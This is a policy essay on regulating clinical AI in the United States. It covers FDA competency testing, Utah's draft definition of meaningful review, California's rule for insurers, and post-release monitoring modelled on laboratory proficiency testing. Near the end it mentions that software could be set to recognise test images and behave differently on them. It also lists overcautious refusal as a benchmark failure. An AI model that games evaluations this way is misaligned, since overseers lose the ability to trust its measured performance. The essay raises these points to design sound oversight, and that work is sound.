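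The paper is not even draft guidance. FDA states that the paper proposes no policy change and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the paper's ideas. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper should inform future guidance. That guidance could take years. Covington points out that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents followed years later.

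The paper describes risk along two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) divides one of them, what the software does, into four positions. All the examples except the X-ray report are the FDA's.

| What the software does | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
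| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | An X-ray report that takes effect once a radiologist signs it |
| Acts fully autonomously | A prescription of antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for strep throat, even with the same supervision. Software that only gives advice can also rank high on this axis. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, contrasts the paper's examples of hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy and adjustments to a patient's long-acting insulin. The software could be limited to advice in both cases, but a mistake about insulin can kill the patient.

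The FDA is considering a higher rating for software that patients use themselves, because they are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. It is also considering one for measurements and laboratory tests, because even professionals often cannot verify the results. Hall Render notes that adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily make an instruction less directive. Because a conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, the FDA would look at how whole conversations are likely to develop.

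The grid leaves unclear whether a system counts as supervised or fully autonomous if a doctor checks every output the day after it takes effect. The answer could change how much evidence the FDA wants. Covington adds that the paper does not specify what evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which generative AI products count as devices. For software outside the FDA's authority, state law may be the main protection.

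### An examination, then supervised practice

When software has a limited range of inputs and outputs, its developer can test a representative sample of them. The FDA doubts this is practical for generative AI, because the range is too large, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency is instead considering a two-part **competency assessment**, modelled loosely on the way doctors qualify. Both parts would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, since the same language model can behave differently in another product.

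The first part is **benchmarking**, a large set of standard tests with no patients involved. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the developer would choose according to the product's use and risk. They fall into four groups:

- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, and admitting uncertainty. Sending everyone to hospital or refusing reasonable requests would count as failures too.
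- **Clinical proficiency:** knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. Tests might include doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, and symptoms that should prompt a further question.
- **Generalisability:** giving consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question, and performing well for people of different ages, dialects and levels of literacy.
- **Agentic skills:** planning several steps safely, noticing when another program has returned an error, and pausing for a person before an irreversible action.

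The developer would fix the scoring rules and pass marks beforehand. Graders, whether human or AI, would have to be independent of both the developer and the company behind the underlying model. This requirement is sensible because some AI graders strongly favour their own answers.

The second part is **clinical confirmation**, which tests the product in real or realistic use. The paper describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

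1. running the product on past patients' data;
2. a "shadow deployment", which is a silent trial under another name;
3. consultations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' assessment of the product's work on real cases;
5. a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

Not every product would need a prospective study. This is one of the few places where a US regulator has described the silent trial as possible evidence for generative AI, though a developer could choose another method. The developer would run the trial instead of each hospital, so a shadow deployment at three large teaching hospitals could easily miss a fault in how a small clinic sends its data.

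If a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. When Danish researchers set X-ray software to miss as many abnormal images as radiologists did, the software's mistakes were on average worse for patients than the radiologists'. A median-clinician standard that considers only the number of errors could let such software pass.

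FDA Law Blog's more basic objection is that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially checks that device makers already carry out under other names. The harder question, it argues, is how to decide what a product with variable outputs must achieve. The paper does not explain how developers should set the requirements that their pass marks would be based on.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. An update can change a language model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination. A software fault can also harm more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can affect every hospital that uses the software on the same day.

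### Monitoring in return for lighter testing

The FDA wants monitoring after release to match the product's risk. Crowell & Moring describe three possible components: repeating the benchmarks against the original pass marks, having clinicians (possibly independent ones) review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could help, and acknowledges that someone would have to evaluate those too. Change control plans could cover some updates.

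In return for this monitoring, the agency might accept more uncertainty when it authorises a product. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics builds tests and prepares FDA applications for such companies, so cheaper authorisation would help its clients.

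The risk of the exchange would depend mainly on how many cases the clinicians read. Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers a day, and the FDA authorises it after 300 test cases with no serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could still be 1%, or 10 serious failures a day. At that rate, clinicians who read a random 100 answers a day have a 95% chance of seeing a serious failure within three days, after about 30 have occurred. If they read 100 a month, it takes three months to reach the same chance, after about 900 failures.

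FDA Law Blog reports that earlier FDA guidance already allowed some evidence to come after a product goes on sale, but that in its experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. According to the blog, the monitoring proposals may also need new legal powers, while the proposals for testing before sale seem to fit existing law. The FDA should not accept weaker evidence before release until it can enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it.

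### Who should carry the duty

According to MedTech Dive, the paper makes monitoring the manufacturer's responsibility, though clinicians, hospitals and insurers may have a role. The FDA asked for views on how to divide the work.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

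The American Hospital Association (AHA) had taken a similar position months before the paper appeared, in response to an earlier FDA request about measuring AI devices in real use (AHA, 2025). It wanted the agency to set monitoring standards for vendors and, according to 24x7, to focus on higher-risk devices. It also warned that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor AI, Healthcare Dive reports. In response to the same request, the American College of Surgeons supported monitoring but wanted vendors to do it. Patients who responded asked for transparent monitoring and for measures that reflect their own experience, such as extra visits and tests after an AI error.

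The American Medical Association (AMA) puts more emphasis on keeping physicians in charge. In June 2026 its members adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). An AMA statement on FDA regulation of generative AI called for risk-based oversight. In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents, under which AI is given clinical authority only when evidence supports it, as reported by Bruce (2026) in *AMA*. That principle would allow a staged release, with less supervision as good results accumulate, but the June policies suggest the AMA would want physicians to keep a large role at every stage.

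As the providers rightly say, a developer can see faults across many hospitals and change the product. But the developer often cannot see what happened to the patient afterwards. If software clears a woman's X-ray and she is diagnosed with lung cancer a year later, the diagnosis is in her hospital's records or a cancer registry. A rule that gave developers the whole duty would also need to require hospitals to send them those results. Existing US rules require this only in part. If someone suspects that a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. Suspected serious injuries must be reported to the manufacturer.

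### Less disclosure, and perhaps more payment

While the FDA considers asking for more evidence, another federal rule is about to reduce what hospitals learn about some predictive tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record systems have had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply and provide summaries of them, often called **model cards**, with facts such as the data used for training and the results of outside tests.

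The HTI-5 rule, published in October 2026, ends both requirements on 28 December, according to sources listed in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Developers can still publish model cards, and hospitals can demand them in contracts, but a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large records company.

A model card helps a hospital decide what to test locally, but does not replace that testing. For example, if a card had shown that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, hospitals would have had reason to check whether the model detected sepsis before treatment began.

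Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, published a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026 and took comments until 1 December. Nonalgorithmic reports that under the draft, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. The test could produce useful evidence if Medicare compared these patients' outcomes with those of similar patients who had ordinary care. If Medicare counted only services and costs, the test could spread unsupervised AI without showing whether it was safe.

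### Utah's definition of meaningful review

States have acted faster than the federal government. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how state rules differ on chatbots, software that writes clinical notes, and mental health tools. Utah has gone furthest in defining when a clinician's review counts as oversight.

On 24 November 2026 the state's AI office published draft language for the 2027 legislative session, prepared with Representative Dave Shallenberger. It has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic explains that the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

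- an **assistive** system drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to act;
- a **directive** system follows an approved protocol and acts before a provider has reviewed the action;
- an **integrated autonomous** system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or prescribes drugs with no meaningful review.

In a **meaningful review**, a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

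- checking only a sample of outputs;
- checking an output once the patient has already received it;
- confirming only that the software worked or that someone filled in a form;
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it;
- giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly, or too little time or information.

This is close to the definition of real-time supervision, with a stricter test of whether the supervision is genuine. The FDA's exemption requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, while Utah's draft would also consider the clinician's working conditions. A radiologist who had to approve 400 X-rays in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. The draft sets no minimum time, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether 72 seconds was enough.

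Batch sign-off, as in Google's g-AMIE, could qualify as meaningful review because nothing reaches the patient until a physician approves it. A panel that rereads 10% of cleared X-rays would not qualify, both because it checks only a sample and because it checks them too late. A doctor who reviewed every prescription the next morning would also be too late to qualify.

### Permission without meaningful review

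Even if they failed that test, directive and autonomous systems could operate under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the kind of temporary contract that governs the Doctronic pilot. Under such an agreement, the state audits the company regularly and can reduce a penalty or give the company time to correct a violation before penalizing it.

Under the *Regulatory Relief Process* of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office reviews a company's proposal before the state signs an agreement, then consults outside experts with clinical, technical and public health experience, including members of the relevant agencies and boards. The company provides a demonstration version for the office to test and attack, its insurance policy and, for generative AI, the test cases from its own attempts to make the system misbehave. Consulting board members before signing would address the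 medical licensing board's complaint that it learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the launch.

The draft would also require hospitals to record six things in writing about every AI tool: its version, its class, the patients it serves, who may act on its outputs and when a clinician must review them, who is told about failures, and who is legally answerable. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. A hospital could record all six without knowing how often the tool is wrong on its own patients. The draft would make hospitals obtain information on how a tool was built and how it performs. This would partly make up for the loss of federal model cards, but the developer's figures may not hold at a given hospital.

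### Who answers for a mistake

Under the draft, no mitigation agreement could waive malpractice liability. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat anyone who controls the system as a health care provider, whom a patient could sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone else who is entitled, or able in practice, to deploy the system, change its settings, direct or limit what it does, or switch it off. The patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

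This gives the people who can prevent harm a strong reason to do so. But the wording is very broad. Nonalgorithmic notes that it could cover a hospital that configures the system. Read literally, it might also cover the on-call radiologist who can switch the software off. Hospitals need to give someone the authority to do that, and few doctors would accept it if it made them personally liable for every error. The legislature could solve this by limiting liability to organisations.

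The draft law would presume that a clinician who followed wrong AI advice met the standard of care, unless the patient showed that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or developer from liability, including for poor monitoring.

That protection could encourage automation bias. Nonalgorithmic summarises an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not accepted the flag. Radiologists who expect juries to punish them for wrongly overriding the AI, and the law to excuse them for wrongly accepting its answer, have good reason to accept it when in doubt.

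Monitoring could reduce this pressure. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8% sided with the patient. A hospital that measures the AI's false-alarm rate can therefore better explain to a court why a careful radiologist might disagree with the software. In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

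### California's rule for insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Hooper, Lundy & Bookman explain that the tools must base decisions on specified information, including the patient's own medical history, and may not rely solely on data about groups. The tools must also be applied fairly to all patients.

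The statute requires insurers to review each tool's performance, use and outcomes periodically, and to revise the tool to make it as accurate and reliable as possible. State regulators can inspect the tool. But the law sets no review interval, sample size or maximum error rate, so an insurer that reviewed a few dozen decisions once a year could claim to comply.

SB 1120 forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, even if the AI is periodically reviewed. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make that decision after considering the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The law does not forbid software to approve a request alone. This is reasonable, because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can deprive the patient of treatment. In cancer screening, by contrast, the results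 that software issues without a person are the negative ones, which are more dangerous to get wrong.

Later review can also show whether a human is really making the required decision. If physicians agree with 99% of the denials an insurer's software suggests, but patients who appeal win half the time, the insurer should investigate whether its physicians are reading the cases. The advocacy group Public Citizen has drafted a similar law for other states. Its *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence* would apply to anyone who makes or advises on coverage decisions, including an insurer's contractors.

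### The medical boards

In December 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, called for doctor-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations take effect only where states adopt them.

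They respond to a real gap. According to slides from a public meeting, published by the State of Utah, there is no established standard for AI that works with limited physician supervision, no framework for judging its competence, and no standard way to report near misses. A board that can suspend a doctor may have no power over a software company, so many states would probably need new laws.

Enforcing doctor-level standards would also require different methods. Medical boards learn of many bad doctors through complaints. For software that handles thousands of patients, a board would also need regular results from random samples, and staff who can interpret them.

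### Substitute, addition or condition

US law can give testing and later review three different roles. The table compares them by what happens before an output takes effect.

| Role of testing and review | Example | Must a clinician check first? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for supervision | LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised to diagnose diabetic eye disease alone | No |
| Addition to supervision | Denials of treatment under SB 1120 | Yes |
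| Condition of an exemption | Directive and autonomous systems under Utah's draft | No, while an agreement is in force |

Testing before sale is a suitable substitute for a clinician's real-time supervision of narrow software such as LumineticsCore, because the developer can measure the software's errors against a clear reference standard. Testing is a weaker substitute for generative AI, so the FDA is considering more monitoring after release. If the FDA adopts that idea, later review would replace some of the testing as well as the clinician's supervision.

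California's approach offers the most protection when the human decision-maker has time to think. It saves the least work, and hospitals could not use it for X-rays that no radiologist is free to read.

For systems that may change after release, a conditional exemption is better because it can end if the results are bad or the company stops collecting them. The agreement has to state how many cases reviewers must read, how soon they must read them, and what error rate suspends the exemption. Doctronic's agreement does not specify an error rate that would suspend its exemption.

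## Making the duties work: reviewers, money and enforcement

A rule that suspends a system when its error rate is too high protects patients only if someone measures the rate honestly, can afford to do so and has the power to act on the result. In the United States, laboratory tests, mammography and hospital doctors' practice already undergo initial and periodic checks, with nobody supervising each case.

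### Laboratories, mammograms and doctors

| | Clinical laboratory | Mammography clinic | Hospital doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | The laboratory verifies each new test on its own equipment | Experts review sample images before accreditation | Colleagues evaluate the doctor's first cases |
| Afterwards | Outside test samples, usually three times a year | Outcome audit every 12 months | Ongoing evaluation, at least once a year |
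| Pass mark | Usually 80% | None for accuracy of reading | Each hospital sets its own |
| Who sees the results | The government and any accrediting body | The clinic's doctors, while inspectors check that the audit took place | Department heads and a hospital committee |
| After a failure | Training, or an order to stop offering the test | Follow-up within the clinic | Closer review, then limits on what the doctor may do |

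The laboratory rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Even if the FDA has cleared a test, a laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision before it reports a patient's result. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal range suits its own patients. In **proficiency testing**, an approved outside organisation then sends the laboratory samples with known contents, usually five at a time, and the laboratory must normally get at least four of the five right. If it fails two rounds out of three, the government can make it stop offering that test.

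Howerton and colleagues (2010) found that failure rates in proficiency testing fell between 1994 and 2006. That suggests laboratories became more accurate, though it does not prove that patients did better. Regulators have not fully enforced the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that regulators seldom imposed the sanctions they proposed.

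Five samples can reveal only gross faults. A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong will still pass a round 92% of the time.

Mammography clinics have to follow up every positive mammogram and compare it with the biopsy result, for each doctor and for the clinic as a whole. They have to investigate a cancer that follows a negative mammogram only if they hear about it. This kind of audit would be nearly useless for software that clears mammograms without a doctor, because the errors that matter are cancers in the mammograms it clears.

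Image quality improved after Congress passed the mammography law in 1992, but reading mammograms remains a concern. In 2017, Lehman and colleagues found that almost half of the US radiologists they studied recalled more women than experts recommend. Radiologists see their recall rates in the yearly audit, but no rule requires them to act on them.

The main rules for evaluating doctors come from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals. Since 2007 it has required a focused evaluation when a doctor joins a hospital or starts a new procedure, and ongoing evaluation after that. Hospitals choose the measures and the number of cases. There is little good evidence that this has improved care, and hospitals rarely share the results outside. A hospital must tell a national data bank if it restricts a doctor for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, but the advocacy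 group Public Citizen found that nearly half of hospitals had not reported any doctors between 1990 and the end of 2007.

### What to copy for AI

The laboratory model is the best of the three for AI, mainly because an outsider supplies the test and a regulator sees the score. But it needs larger samples and some other changes.

**Independent reviewers.** The seller of a system should not choose the cases, read them or decide what counts as an error. A hospital that has already cut the radiologist posts the software replaced is not neutral either. But outside readers are expensive and may not know local practice. A reasonable compromise is for an outside body to draw the sample, local doctors to read it, and outside doctors to reread a small part.

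The mammography audit shows why pass marks need to be fixed beforehand. Some hospitals have sicker patients, which is the usual objection to a single mark, but risk adjustment can account for much of that difference. As in a hospital's own tests, the most dangerous errors need a separate limit.

If the rule doesn't set a minimum sample size and review interval, a busy department will choose to review very few cases. A fixed percentage would also produce too small a sample at a small clinic. The regulator could instead specify what the review must be able to detect, such as an 80% chance of noticing a rise in errors from 5% to 8% within two weeks. A hospital of any size would then have to review about 383 cases every two weeks.

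A hospital can switch off its own copy of a faulty product, but only the manufacturer or the FDA can deal with the copies elsewhere, so fault reports need to reach one of them. The information the FDA now receives is poor. Price notes that hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and that manufacturers submit almost 97% of device reports. Nearly a third of reports are late, most of those by more than six months. Among reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, 98% concerned five products.

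**Publication.** Hospitals choosing a product need to know how it has performed elsewhere, but publishing results can change behaviour for the worse. After New York began publishing death rates for heart surgeons' patients, some surgeons said they had become reluctant to operate on the sickest people. The equivalent for X-ray software would be to send more of the difficult images to a radiologist, which would do little harm. A bigger worry is that hospitals may judge the software's results too leniently to make their own figures look better. Published results should therefore be grouped at first by product and software version, with each hospital's own figures going to the regulator.

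### How much hospitals can do

The latest national figures on testing come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records. The table covers the hospitals that used it.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | At least a few models | Did not know |
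|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Hospitals were testing models more thoroughly than in 2023, when 63% had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also gives the 58.1% mentioned earlier for monitoring, which matches the share of hospitals that monitored all or most models. Another fifth monitored a few.

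Still, the figures probably overstate how much hospitals test their models. Only about half of those invited replied, and a hospital could answer yes whether it had checked 20 cases or 20,000. The survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet roughly one in five of those people did not know whether anyone had tested the models for bias, and hardly any said that nobody had.

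Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, set a much higher standard in late 2024. He said that no US health system could continuously validate its AI because hospitals lack full follow-up data on their patients, according to HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight* (2024). A hospital may well monitor its software in the survey's sense without meeting Califf's standard.

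Small hospitals are further behind on testing. Chang and colleagues found that medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes the same pattern in the 2023 data, with less testing at rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. For predictive AI, this gap does limited harm because small hospitals also use less of it. In 2024, 59% of hospitals with under 100 beds had predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest.

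*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. A third of all hospitals had a chatbot for patients. After adjustment for size, ownership and other factors, small remote hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but about equally likely to use generative AI. Generative systems, which are the hardest to test, have therefore spread to the hospitals least able to test them, and the 2024 testing figures do not cover these systems.

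Cost explains much of the gap. Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney model at a hospital and fit it into the clinical routine. The American College of Radiology (2026) points out that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. It says large institutions may be able to absorb the cost, but most practices will have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

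Small hospitals also face a statistical problem that money alone will not solve. Reading 383 cases a fortnight means reading about 28 a day, which takes a radiologist about an hour at two minutes each. That is little for a network that clears 400 X-rays a day, but a hospital that clears 40 would have to reread 70% of them and would save very little work.

### Sharing the work

Ten such hospitals could meet the same standard by rereading about three X-rays a day each and pooling the results. The pooled figures could hide a fault at just one hospital, but a version of proficiency testing would help find it. Several times a year, an outside body could send each hospital a few dozen images with known answers, through the same connections that carry patients' images. Such a test would probably have exposed the file-format fault at SickKids.

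The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares a product's performance at each site with national benchmarks. It has asked the FDA to make registry membership a condition of any future exemption from review for radiology AI, and to publish summaries of the results. The college would gain from that rule, but the proposal is sound. For unsupervised software, hospitals would also have to send the registry random rereads, since there would be no radiologists' reports to compare with the AI's.

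Accreditation could make hospitals take part. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor quality, assess risk and bias, and report safety events confidentially. Practical guides and a voluntary certificate are to follow. A voluntary certificate will mostly attract hospitals that already do this work. The Joint Commission would have far more effect if it made local testing a condition of ordinary accreditation, which few hospitals can do without. But that would force some small hospitals to give up useful tools unless someone else paid for the testing.

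CHAI once proposed a network of **assurance laboratories**, independent centres that would test AI products on data from many hospitals. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the free-market Paragon Health Institute, lists several objections to the plan: rich hospitals might dominate the data, large technology companies might gain influence over the tests of their rivals' products, and nobody had shown who would pay. Coleman and Pencina consider it unrealistic to expect hospitals to pay, but say that developers might cover some of the cost in the hope of passing it on.

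A developer that picks and pays its own tester can switch to a more lenient one. It would be safer if developers paid a fee for each site into a common fund and the registry chose the tester. Hospitals would bear some of the cost through higher prices, but small hospitals would share the cost of one good test instead of each paying for a poor one.

Coleman and Pencina also discuss a model based directly on CLIA, in which each hospital has an accredited AI unit that validates and monitors its systems. They like that the units would be close to local patients, but doubt that most hospitals could staff one. They also worry that a unit that found a fault would have no clear way to warn other units.

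To address that last problem, Price proposes that hospitals and developers report performance, both good and bad, to the FDA in a standard form. If a system worked unusually well for one group of patients, or a hospital found a better way to fit it into nurses' work, others could copy the success. Epic already learns across hospitals through its Cosmos product, but only customers who share their data with the company can use it.

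Reporting good results would also let the FDA calculate an error rate, because routine performance reports would include the total number of outputs. The agency's incident reports give only the errors.

To pay for this, Price suggests that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public insurance programmes, could attach a reporting duty to its payments for AI, much as it has tied payments to hospitals' readmission rates. This seems the most promising funding idea, because it reaches small hospitals and gives them a reason to comply. Price concedes that some developers might share less willingly if rivals can copy what works, but thinks the effect would be small, since hospitals mostly improve their routines to treat patients better.

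### Moving the checks from before sale to after it

Coleman and Pencina call the FDA's review before sale necessary but insufficient, and want to add voluntary monitoring for products that pose a real risk of harm and have unpredictable outputs. They don't go as far as proposing less testing before release, though regulators could perhaps ask for less if monitoring afterwards worked well. Products that adapt to new data would undergo **periodic revalidation**, in which someone retests the product on the manufacturer's original test data, less and less often if the results stay stable. Monitoring would track errors and safety events in use for products whose design makes their answers vary. Hospitals would share summary figures without moving patients' records.

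The plan is cheap, and it spares hospitals from collecting and labelling new test cases. Its weakness is that it selects products for being "unpredictable", which Coleman and Pencina mainly use to mean that the same input can produce different outputs. The SickKids model, the first Epic sepsis model and the Mayo Clinic's artery software failed or faltered because their inputs changed, and rerunning the original test data would not have revealed the problem. Revalidation would also apply to few products at present, since the FDA has not yet authorised any AI that changes its own parameters automatically, according to Price. Coleman and Pencina do allow tests on hospitals' own data, and count unrepresentative training data as a reason for monitoring. Routinely using local data in revalidation would fix much of the problem.

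In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from repeated review. These products detect abnormalities, help to diagnose them, or move urgent scans up the queue. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with clearance for one relevant product could sell others without a new application, provided that it trained users and had a plan to monitor performance. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, and blames regulation.

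The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency's best evidence was that, over several years, it had put every application for one type of product on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from manufacturers that already had a similar product on the market, so a first clearance is a poor guide to whether a manufacturer's next product will be ready.

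Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice faults and that reports of harm were rare. The FDA answered that a radiologist often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one until the patient has had a biopsy. It also replied that incident reports do not record errors such as false positives, and that recalls may be rare partly because its reviewers catch problems first (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). Under the exemption, the manufacturer would also have decided what monitoring was enough. The FDA pointed companies to predetermined change control plans instead. The agency thought it had no legal power to grant the exemption, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

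The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including those with novel designs, and not only small changes to existing ones. The American College of Radiology did not reject the idea outright, but its members feared that responsibility for safety would pass from the FDA and manufacturers to hospitals without any funding. Patients at small hospitals would have borne most of the risk, because nobody there could check the manufacturer's claims.

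The refusal was right, and the case for it is even stronger for software that works without a radiologist, because Harrison.ai's proposal at least assumed that a qualified person would look at each image. Despite the refusal, the agency has granted breakthrough status to the company's report-drafting software, which the company announced in November 2026 in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation brings closer contact with reviewers and faster handling, but it is not permission to sell.

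### Reviews that exist only on paper

A hospital can satisfy most monitoring rules by filling in forms. Most of the incident reports about AI devices that Price describes gave the problem only as "malfunction", and many left out basic facts such as the date. An inspector who checks only that such reports exist will learn very little.

Results that are too good are an easily spotted sign of careless review. Suppose radiologists disagreed with the software on 5% of X-rays in the silent trial, but the hospital later logs 300 rereads and no disagreements. If the true rate were still 5%, the chance of that would be about one in five million. Probably nobody reread the X-rays properly, although the software may have improved or the reviewers may be using a looser definition of an error.

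The inspector could also:

- compare the times at which reviewers opened and closed each case, since 100 X-rays in ten minutes, or a year's reviews in the week before the visit, are hard to explain;
- draw the random sample again from the system's logs, to see whether difficult cases have gone missing;
- take cancers from a registry and look up what the software, and any reviewer, had said about the earlier images;
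- have an outside radiologist reread 50 cases that the hospital marked as correct;
- ask what the hospital last changed because of a review.

Inspectors can make careful review harder to fake by planting errors. If an inspector adds ten X-rays with known abnormalities to the review queue, labelled as normal by the software, a careful reader might catch eight, while one who approves everything will catch none. The hospital must keep these cases out of real patients' records, and reviewers should know that they will be tested but not when.

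The people being tested may also handle test cases differently from real ones. Laboratories have been caught sending proficiency samples to other laboratories to check their answers, so the rules require staff to treat these samples like any patient's. Software could also be set to recognise test images, which is a good reason to send them through the ordinary feed under invented names and to use different images each time.

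If penalties take away a hospital's software whenever it reports a bad result, the hospital will soon stop looking for them. In laboratory regulation, a first failure may lead only to retraining, but a laboratory that deliberately sends the samples it is being tested on to another laboratory can lose its certificate for a year. AI rules should likewise not penalize a hospital for finding a fault if it reports the fault and stops the system in time. A hospital that fabricates its rereads should lose permission to use the system unsupervised.
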